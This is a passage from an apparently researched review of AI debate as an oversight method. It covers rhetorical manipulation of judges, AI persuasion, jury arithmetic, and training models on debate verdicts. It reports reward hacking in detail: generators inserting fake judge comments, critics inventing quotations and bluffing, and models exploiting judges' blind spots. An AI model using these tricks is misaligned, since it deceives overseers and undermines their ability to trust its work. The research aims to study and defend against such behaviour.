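Six AI models judged the altered debates before any person saw them. Liu and colleagues kept a version only if at least one model switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new one. The kept versions changed about a quarter of the models' verdicts, but the selection guaranteed part of that change. It did not guarantee any effect on people, though text that sways AI models is probably more likely than average to sway people too. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of using jargon without checking whether it works. They may understate what a debater could achieve by trying many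 versions on human judges and keeping the most successful.

The opponent's speeches stayed the same in every version, so the opponent could not offer a third explanation when faced with a false choice between two, or translate jargon into plain language. A real opponent could do both, which might reduce the effect of these tactics.

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered a questionnaire that gives some idea of whether pointing out a trick would help. The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected. The judges who identified the manipulated side were also about as accurate as the others (52% against 51%), since that side was right about half the time. Judges who said they were familiar with the trick chose the manipulated side as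 often as those who weren't.

A dishonest opponent could also make false accusations of trickery. In the plain debates, 49% of judges reported noticing biased behaviour, nearly as many as the 55% in the altered ones. Judges who struggle to tell the two apart might believe a false accusation against a debater who argued plainly.

Part of the effect may come from judges responding to evidence rather than making an error, because the longer speeches included an extra reason with its own supporting facts. The other three kinds of manipulation added no such reasons, and their estimated effects were 7.1 to 9.2 points.

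The plain debates also left judges close to chance, so rhetoric could more easily decide the outcome. Liu and colleagues' model implies that a manipulation multiplied the odds of choosing the manipulated side by 1.44. If that figure held elsewhere and only the dishonest side used manipulation, a judge's accuracy would fall from 60% to 51%, but only from 90% to 86%. Rhetoric should therefore do the most damage when the evidence leaves judges unsure.

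### Skilled persuaders

The debaters in that experiment followed instructions to use one trick at a time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models set up to be as persuasive as possible. People rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had researched the issues for about eight hours each and could earn cash bonuses. They moved opinions 8.3 points relative to an unrelated chat, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further.

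AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

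Those claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied (0.05).

Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. The research also measured opinions about policy, which have no answer key. The results show that a debater could gain support by making more claims than anyone can check, but not how much of that support would remain after an equally capable opponent replied.

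### Better advocates before AI judges

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave both sides an advocate in 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case. Four AI models of differing skill wrote the arguments, and 20 models or model settings judged the cases. Each advocate argued for a randomly assigned side, so if skill made no difference, each should have won about half the time. The stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%.

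A stronger advocate's win isn't necessarily a mistake. The real judges disagreed on these cases, so there is no agreed right answer, and a better advocate may find a better legal point. To separate content from style, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but the changes were small and none was significant.

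Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments for the same side, and they agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Like the AI judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o's last, but neither graduate did. The AI judges were apparently responding partly to something the graduates did not value.

A judge that skilled advocates rarely sway may still be a poor judge. GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting was among the judges least affected by the advocates' skill. But it changed 58% of its verdicts when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two arguments, and it switched sides 82% of the time after hearing only an argument against its first answer. It seems it could not tell which argument was better.

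Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* reports Suttle's concern that persuadable judges favour whoever can afford the best advocates. AI debate can remove that advantage by using two copies of the same model, but the false answer may still be easier to argue for than the true one.

### Limits on length

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence here for limiting length, though it restricted length and speed together and had no opponent. Some debate experiments already limit length. Carro and colleagues, for example, set a 100-word limit, mainly to keep human judges' attention, but did not compare it with unlimited debate, so their results don't show whether the limit protects judges.

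A word limit doesn't prevent jargon or fallacies, and it can hurt an honest debater whose answer takes longer to explain. An organiser could also limit the number of separate claims, which would target the apparent cause more directly, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Swapping the speaking order

Swapping the order has better support as a test for bias. It revealed order bias in Carro and colleagues' small AI judges. Suttle and Lillis found that reversing the order changed 11% to 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

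Some of those changes would have happened even if the order had stayed the same. With no arguments to read, the Gemini model behind the 11% figure gave its usual answer 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs would disagree in about 8% to 15% of cases. The 11% falls within that range, so order may have had no effect on this model. An organiser should therefore repeat some debates in the same order to measure how often the verdict changes without a swap.

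Human judges may have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues' participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story kept the same order throughout, so the two stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier. The six AI models did worse on those two stories, with 5 correct verdicts out of 12 in the plain debates, compared with 8 out of 12 on the other two. Four stories are too few to settle whether speaking order caused the difference among human judges.

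An organiser can have an AI judge assess a debate in both orders and accept the verdict only if it is the same each time. This removes verdicts that depend on order but leaves some cases undecided. People can't reread a debate afresh, so half of a group should see each order.

The way an AI judge receives the arguments can also affect its verdict. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11% of the time when it read an opposing argument on its own, but 55% of the time when the argument came as a reply to its earlier answer. An organiser who wants an AI judge's initial opinion should therefore collect it in a separate session.

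### Verified quotations and written criteria

Verifying quotations, as Khan and colleagues did, stops debaters from inventing evidence but not from presenting real evidence misleadingly. Liu and colleagues' debaters had to stay within the facts of the story, but the manipulations still shifted verdicts. Verification should help more against a debater who makes many false claims, if it covers the claims as well as any quotations.

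*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives the judge written instructions to ignore persuasive language and rule only on whether the original answer is correct. The judge is also told to reject a solution that cites an advanced result without proving it, because the debater might have made the result up. This rule is easier to follow than the instruction to ignore persuasion, because it gives the judge something specific to check, while a judge may not notice what is persuading it.

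For human judges, Liu and colleagues propose a checklist covering evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments, but they did not test one. Judges' explanations in their study offer some support for the idea. In a story about a stolen necklace, the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else, such as an innocent colonel's large pockets. But in another story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Across all four stories, judges who cited it sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time. A checklist might therefore improve accuracy in some cases without making judges resistant to rhetoric.

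*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists systematic human error as an open problem and suggests letting debaters block some questions from reaching the judge. This is only a proposal, and the rules would have to prevent a dishonest debater from blocking questions that would expose its dishonesty.

### Exchanging the sides' styles

An organiser can test for judge hacking by rewriting a debate so that each side makes its own case in the other's style. If the verdict follows the style instead of the evidence, the organiser should not rely on it. Liu and colleagues came close to this test when they applied the same kinds of manipulation to both sides of each story, but they did so to measure the effect. Nobody in these studies used such a test to decide which verdicts to accept.

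This test is easy to run with an AI judge. The organiser can prepare each debate in two styles and two speaking orders, then set aside any verdict that changes across the four versions. Someone should check that the rewriting hasn't added or removed evidence, as it did with the longer speeches.

With human judges, the test would need about 125 people for each version to detect a gap as large as the 17 points in Liu and colleagues' results, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect that large. That is too many for most single disputes. An organiser could instead run the test once on a set of practice debates with known answers and combine the results to see how much style affects that kind of judge.

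## Combining the verdicts of several judges

Taking the majority verdict of several judges may cancel out individual quirks, such as a preference for long speeches or a distrust of technical vocabulary. This depends on how accurate the judges are and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's arithmetic

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out how accurate a majority vote should be. Suppose three judges are each right with probability *p*, and one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. All three are right with probability *p*³, and exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For judges who are right 60% of the time, these probabilities are 0.216 and 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Seven such judges reach 71.0%, and a large enough panel is almost always right.

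When judges are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and the majority of seven 29.0%. People answering Koriat's misleading questions were usually wrong, so polling more of them would have made the verdict worse.

Condorcet also assumed that judges are equally able. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the organiser would do better to follow the best judge alone. In their review *Making better decisions in groups*, Bang and Frith (2017) often recommend giving more reliable members more weight. The organiser then has to know who is reliable, but rank and confidence are imperfect clues.

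A group's majority verdict can be more accurate than its best member's when the members have similar ability and make independent errors. Bang and Frith cite studies of skin and breast cancer diagnosis in which doctors judged independently and their majority verdict was more accurate than the best single doctor's.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for what shared mistakes cost. Suppose each of *K* judges errs with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. A correlation of 0 means that the judges err independently, and 1 means that they always err on the same questions. The share of the panel that errs then has a variance of

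ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*.

If ρ is 0, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of judges. If ρ is 1, the bracket equals *K* and cancels it, so the panel's verdict varies as much as a single judge's. Between these values, the panel is equivalent to *K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, seven judges are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and even a very large panel is equivalent to no more than two.

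To calculate a majority's accuracy from a correlation, we also need to know how the errors cluster. One common model, the beta-binomial, lets the chance of a right answer vary from question to question, so judges tend to be right together on some questions and wrong together on others. The table applies this model to judges who are each right 60% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
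|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.2 | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| 0.7 | 60.3% | 60.4% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 removes more than half of the gain from having seven judges, and AI judges' errors can be much more correlated than that. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 in juries of MiniMax models. Calculations that assumed independence differed from the juries' real accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one set of tasks and 9.3 on another. The beta-binomial model cut those errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points, but it used correlations estimated from the juries' own votes, so it might predict the accuracy of new juries less well.

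Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that AI judges share training data and methods, so models with different names may still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek was given 83 questions that another judging model, Jev, had confidently got wrong. The jury gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them.

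Laddha and colleagues found that such panels can add very little. They had 16 small AI models judge whether solutions to test questions were correct, given a reference answer. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The ten possible juries of three drawn from the five best judges were right between 88.82% and 89.61% of the time. Three judges this accurate whose errors were independent would have reached about 97%. The best jury's lead of 0.06 points is smaller than the standard error of about 0.12 points, and it comes from picking the best of ten juries after seeing the results. The jury also cost three times as much to run as one judge.

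### Voting apart or talking first

Discussion can make judges' errors more alike. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, though they almost never made the mistake when answering alone. When one other person gave the right answer, people went along with the actors about a quarter as often.

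People can also converge without any pressure to conform. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students to estimate quantities such as Switzerland's population density and to revise their answers over several rounds. Students who saw each other's estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. Someone who saw only the final answers might have mistaken their narrow range for strong evidence.

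Later experiments found that social influence can help. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) put people in networks where each person saw a few others' estimates and everyone was equally visible. The average estimate improved, because people who started closer to the truth tended to revise less. When everyone saw the same central person, the result depended on how good that person's estimate was. Navajas and colleagues (2018) had members of a large audience in Buenos Aires estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five after a brief discussion. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

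Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found that much of the disagreement depends on how people's first estimates are spread. Suppose five people estimate the size of a crowd of 100 as 60, 80, 90, 110 and 1,000. Their average is 268 because of one wild guess. Now suppose that, after they talk, the group's answer is one third one person's estimate and two thirds the original average. If that person said 90, the answer falls to about 209. Giving this extra weight to any of the first four people would improve the answer, and only the person who said 1,000 would make it worse. But if the first estimates cluster evenly around the truth, giving one person extra influence usually adds error.

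They tested this on data from four earlier experiments, with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. Concentrated influence reduced the error when a skewed curve with a long upper tail fitted the first estimates better than a symmetrical one, and increased it when the symmetrical curve fitted better. Most of the tasks had skewed estimates.

This explanation applies to numerical estimates. A judge choosing between two answers can't be wrong by a factor of ten, so discussion loses one of its main advantages. It can still help if one judge can show the others why an answer is right, as in Trouche and colleagues' puzzle groups. When nobody can do that, Koriat's pairs suggest that discussion strengthens whichever answer was already popular.

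### Panels of people after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested discussion and voting as well as single judges. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate, answered alone, and then discussed the question in online rooms of two to four people. A neutral coordinator ended each discussion after three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale.

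In another experiment, 105 people each joined two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could easily be due to chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76. In both cases, anyone who relied on the judges' confidence would have trusted their verdict more, despite little or no gain in accuracy.

To test voting, Carro and colleagues reused data from 216 participants in these two experiments and the single-judge one, sorting them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, the number of groups that were right rose from 33 (45.8%) to 47 (65.3%). Both increases were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

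These gains, measured in groups, come from reading a debate. To learn what voting added, we have to compare the groups with individuals who also read a debate. If each judge is right 57.6% of the time, as in the single-judge experiment, a majority vote of three independent judges would be right 61.3% of the time, close to the 62.5% that Carro and colleagues found.

The comparison is rough, because the groups came from three experiments and the 57.6% figure describes only one of them. Across all three experiments, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) were right after the debate, and a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time. Members of a group also faced the same question, so harder questions would make them err together. With 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so voting may have added nothing. Weighted voting was right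 in two more groups than plain voting.

The results are more informative when split by whether most members of a group began with the correct general belief about the subject. Each row of the table covers 36 groups, and the figures for individuals combine the three experiments.

| General belief | Individuals right after debate | Groups with this majority, before debate | Groups with this majority, after debate |
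|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Mistaken | 44% | 19.4% | 41.7% |

This is roughly what Condorcet's jury theorem predicts. Judges did better as a group only if they were usually right individually. Debate helped groups with mostly mistaken beliefs a good deal, but they were still wrong more often than right.

### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also built panels of three and seven AI judges. They told each judge to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief, and split the panels 2–1 or 4–3. Half of the panels had a mistaken majority, so accuracy near 50% is partly a result of the design.

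In panels made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4, voting after a debate raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a significant change. Requiring the judges to discuss the question until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Most of this loss came from panels with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. A judge in the minority changed its answer 54% of the time when the panel had to agree, compared with 25% when it didn't.

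Larger panels were not significantly more accurate under any of the methods. With majority voting, for example, panels of three judges were 53.8% accurate and panels of seven were 56.3% accurate. This is weak evidence against larger panels in general, because a 4–3 split gives the majority the same one-vote lead as a 2–1 split. If each judge follows its assigned belief, the extra judges can't change the outcome.

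Discussion did help one kind of panel, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). These panels had seven judges drawn from five different models, and each judge was given a demographic profile, such as a religion and a political party. In uniform panels of seven, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion. The next table shows how judges in the minority responded to discussion when they did not have to agree.

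| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave up the right answer | Mistaken minority judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities gave in to the majority far more often than mistaken ones. This counts against the claim that lies are harder to defend, although the judges may have been following the instruction to hold a mistaken belief more firmly. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern, but the change was statistically clear only with seven judges. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the profiles together, so we can't tell which mattered. They also never tested voting in diverse panels, the arrangement that should work best by Condorcet's arithmetic.

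Laddha and colleagues also found that discussion hurt. They had three small judge models criticise each other's verdicts and revise their own for up to five rounds. The best panel, three copies of one model, reached 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for that model alone. The best panel of different models reached 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge that had been right.

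### Errors that a debater can seek out

The arithmetic so far applies to a fixed question, but debaters influence which question the judges decide. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. He proposes juries as a partial remedy, but warns that juries can amplify errors their members share.

Debate gives a dishonest debater many places to look for such errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the underlying argument as a tree of smaller questions, with people's judgments at the ends of the branches. Suppose there are 100 of these final questions. On 90 of them, each juror is right 80% of the time, but on the other ten a common misconception lowers this to 30%. If questions came up at random, one juror would be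 right 75% of the time and a jury of seven 88%, so a trial with random questions would show the jury to be a clear improvement. But if the dishonest debater can lead the argument to one of the ten, one juror is right 30% of the time and the jury only 13%.

Rhetoric can have the same effect. Manipulation as effective as that in Liu and colleagues' detective stories would lower a single judge's accuracy from 60% to 51%. If it worked equally well on every juror, the accuracy of a jury of seven would fall from 71% to 52%. The jury would lose nearly all its advantage over a single judge, because every juror would move in the same direction.

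Carro and colleagues' results fit the warning about shared errors. Majorities with a mistaken belief mostly stayed wrong, among both people and AI judges. But the experimenters gave the AI judges their shared belief, so the AI result illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. The experimenters also assigned the statements that the debaters defended, and the debaters did not search for questions that the jury would get wrong. None of these studies tested whether a diverse jury can withstand a debater who searches for such questions. The evidence that juries help is even weaker, since the human groups' advantage over individuals could be due to chance.

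### Setting up a panel

An organiser can measure shared errors before relying on a panel. Suppose two judges answer 200 practice questions with known answers and each gets 40 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about eight questions. If both are wrong on 24, the correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5, and a panel of three judges with errors this correlated would be equivalent to only 1.5 independent judges. The organiser should check the answer key for any question that every judge got wrong, since a faulty key makes the judges' errors look more correlated than they are.

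The practice questions should include some that a dishonest debater would choose, such as questions about common misconceptions. The panel should also have to beat its best member. To keep that comparison fair, the organiser can use half of the questions to pick the best judge, then compare that judge with the panel on the other half.

It makes sense to choose judges who make different errors, not just judges with different labels. For people, this may mean including some who start from opposite beliefs about the subject. For AI judges, it means trying models from several developers and keeping those whose mistakes overlap least. If an organiser expects the panel to split along known lines, they could also require support from both sides, as bridging does, though this would leave more cases undecided.

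Each judge should record a verdict and a probability before seeing anyone else's. Asking each judge what share of the panel they expect to agree with them is also useful. Bang and Frith describe a rule that picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, and report that it beats both majority and confidence-weighted voting. Suppose 65% of a crowd says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and expects 80% to agree. The other 35% says Canberra, but expects 60% to say Sydney. On average, the crowd predicts that 73% will choose Sydney and 27% will choose Canberra. Canberra actually gets 35%, so the rule picks it.

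The rule works only if people with the right answer know that others will get it wrong. Koriat's participants got better at spotting misleading questions once he told them the answers, which suggests that people who know an answer can often predict others' mistakes. None of the panels above used this rule after a debate.

If the judges then discuss the case, the organiser should keep the private verdicts as the official result unless discussion improved accuracy in the trial. Judges who change their minds should name the argument or evidence that persuaded them, so that someone can check it. The judges shouldn't have to agree, and the organiser should record a 4–3 split as 4–3, together with the measured correlation. Even a 7–0 vote may be little more reliable than one judge's verdict if the judges usually make the same mistakes.

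## Training AI models on debate verdicts

A judge or panel that does well in a trial may do much worse once AI models train on its verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI model judges the attempts and its judgements determine the reward. This lets developers train models on tasks that no program can score, such as summarising a long document. The risk is reward hacking, in which a model receives more reward while doing the intended task worse.

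### Why an accurate judge can fail

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then correct 86% of the time. But the 20% is an average. The judge might accept only 16% of most wrong answers but 96% of those written in a particular confident style, which make up one in twenty. Because the judge accepts answers in that style more often than right answers, training on its verdicts makes the style more common. If every wrong answer ends up in that style, the judge's verdicts are correct only 56% of the time, even if the model still gets 60% of questions right.

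Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this by training two small models on school mathematics problems against judges that never changed and could not see the reference answers. In one pairing, the judge accepted 57% of the model's answers to new problems before training and 91% after, while the model's accuracy on those problems fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings. When Wang instead rewarded the larger model for matching the reference answers, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it could have improved more than it did with the judges. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with this reward.

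Some of the mistakes that judges accepted were obvious. The strongest judge approved an answer that correctly worked out how many pictures each of three children had drawn (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Late in training, that judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the others accepted 76% to 99%.

Testing a judge alone may not reveal whether a model trained on its verdicts will learn to exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two related judges on hard problems. Models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. The best predictor of which flaw a model would exploit first was how often the model already produced it, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. A flaw that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded 12 times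 per thousand answers, while one that appears in 0.1% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about once. The researchers had taught the models these flaws beforehand, so exploitation may start more slowly without that training, but the result is a good reason to audit the judge and the model together.

### An early self-play result

Debate might protect the judge from tricks, because an opponent has a reason to expose the ones that work. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, by having copies of it debate each other about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had first trained on human judges' verdicts, and a debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side.

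The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before self-play. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no similar gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted text had already appeared in its first.

Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when it read two consultants' cases side by side, neither written in reply to the other. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the opponent may matter more during training, because a bare assertion looks weak next to a case with better evidence. Because they assigned the sides, their experiment shows that the judge's verdicts improved, but not that the model learned to give better answers itself.

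### The Google DeepMind study

In August 2026 a team at Google DeepMind tested training on debate verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A generator solved a competition mathematics problem, and a critic then argued that the solution was wrong. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both roles under different instructions and learned from both. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team kept unchanged throughout training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

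The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each exchange. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the generator, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The team used the correct answers only to measure accuracy and to train a separate model for comparison.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy soon peaked and then fell. The generator learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly, reached a higher peak and stayed close to it.

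| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers gives a rough ceiling, which is 4.67 points (before rounding) above training on verdicts from the judge alone. Training on debate verdicts gained 2.11 of those points, or 45%, which the team calls the share of the performance gap recovered.

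That share is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of the team's 95% interval, the same gain would close about 66% of the gap. The team also treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes all these intervals too narrow.

### Why the stable judge matters more

The team tracked the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it:

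MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Here TP and FN count the right answers the judge accepts and rejects, while FP and TN count the wrong answers the judge accepts and rejects. The judge in the earlier macro-F1 example, who accepted 64 of 80 right answers and 5 of 20 wrong ones, has an MCC of (64 × 15 − 5 × 16) / √(69 × 80 × 20 × 31), or 0.48. Suppose the model then learns to get the judge to accept 15 of the 20 wrong answers. The reward rises because the judge accepts 79 answers instead of 69, but the MCC falls to 0.05.

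In the team's runs, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed level for much longer with one. This matters more than the two-point gain because a developer training on a task with no answer key can see the reward but not the accuracy. Without a critic, the developer would have to stop near the peak to avoid losing accuracy, but the reward doesn't show where the peak is. Comparing the two peaks makes training without a critic look better than it would be in practice, since the team needed the true answers to find those peaks.

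Debate was stable but took longer to reach its peak, because the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles in balance, and because only half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems.

### The critic that won almost every time

Debate did not work at first. In preliminary runs with no limit on the critic's visible output, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Accuracy collapsed, according to the team's blog post on the study. The team concluded that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

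To remedy this, it limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that increased the further a critique went over the limit, but did not limit the critic's hidden reasoning. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Even with these limits, critics used bold text and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution.

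Asking the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward of 1 − *r* came only from votes against the generator. The team accepts this to some extent, since a developer would deploy only the generator's first answer and discard the critic. The blog post compares the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth.

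The comparison weakens when the judge cannot tell a strong objection from a merely forceful one. A word limit makes bluster less effective, but it also leaves less room to explain a subtle error, so some flawed solutions may go undetected. The team found another sign that the judge was limiting the critic's progress. A critic trained separately using true answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but progress was slow when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.

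### An extra round for a weaker judge

The Google DeepMind team tested whether more debate could make up for a worse judge. They turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its written reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded by bluffing, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. The team then let the generator answer the critique before the verdict.

The weakened judge's MCC held up best with this rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. Accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the model came close to its accuracy under the normal judge with only a critique. A false quotation does less damage when the generator can reply to it, but the generator also began using capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from the extra round, so it may be unnecessary when the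 judge is capable.

### Experiments that point the other way

The Google DeepMind team compares its experiment with a similar one by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen3 model as both generator and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose more with debate than without a critic. But the judge got worse, increasingly rejecting correct solutions, because the critic learned to call every solution wrong. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final speech, when the generator could no longer reply.

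Accuracy can rise even when the judge rejects most right solutions, because training compares different solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, right solutions still get a higher reward on average. If the critic always wins, every solution gets zero reward and the model has nothing to learn from. That may be why accuracy collapsed in Google DeepMind's runs without word limits.

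According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when a judge tends to reject a particular kind of right answer, a model trained on its verdicts can turn that tendency into a rule. A jury doesn't fix this if its members share the tendency.

Several differences in the set-ups could explain why Google DeepMind's judge held up better. Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its problems before training, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) to leave room for improvement. Google DeepMind used a more capable model on harder problems. Wells and colleagues also let the critic write several hundred words, far above the 150-word limit. Their results come from a single run of each version, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

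Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, questioned whether the critic needs training. They imitated training with best-of-N selection, in which they sampled several answers and kept the one the judge scored highest. In a pool of 50 answers, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when one answer is drawn at random, and an 18% chance when the best of ten draws is kept. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and critiques for 28 programming problems, logic puzzles and formal proofs, and weaker models judged them.

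Without a critic, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy on the programs and proofs. Adding a critic countered this, but picking the most damaging critiques worked no better, within the margin of error, than using ordinary ones. Rebuttals helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, which were written in the proof-checking language Lean. On those proofs, debate also did no better than letting the solver think longer.

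Google DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest the opposite, since an untrained critic did no better than no critic. Both results could be right, because best-of-N selection works on one question at a time and so can't show a model learning a trick on one problem and using it on others. Google DeepMind found signs that such tricks carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. An ordinary critic may be good enough until the generator has learned these tricks. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its questions may have been too easy, and its selection too mild, for the benefit of a better critic to show.

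An August 2026 experiment with images varied the judge instead. It adapted Irving and colleagues' pixel game, using as the judge a small classifier that saw only 4 of an image's 36 squares. An agent named what the image showed and chose squares to support its answer, and in debate an opponent chose half of them. With a frozen judge, a consultant (an agent with no opponent) that searched for the most convincing squares named the right answer 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points less often than one that chose squares at random. In debate, searching equally hard changed accuracy by at most 4 points.

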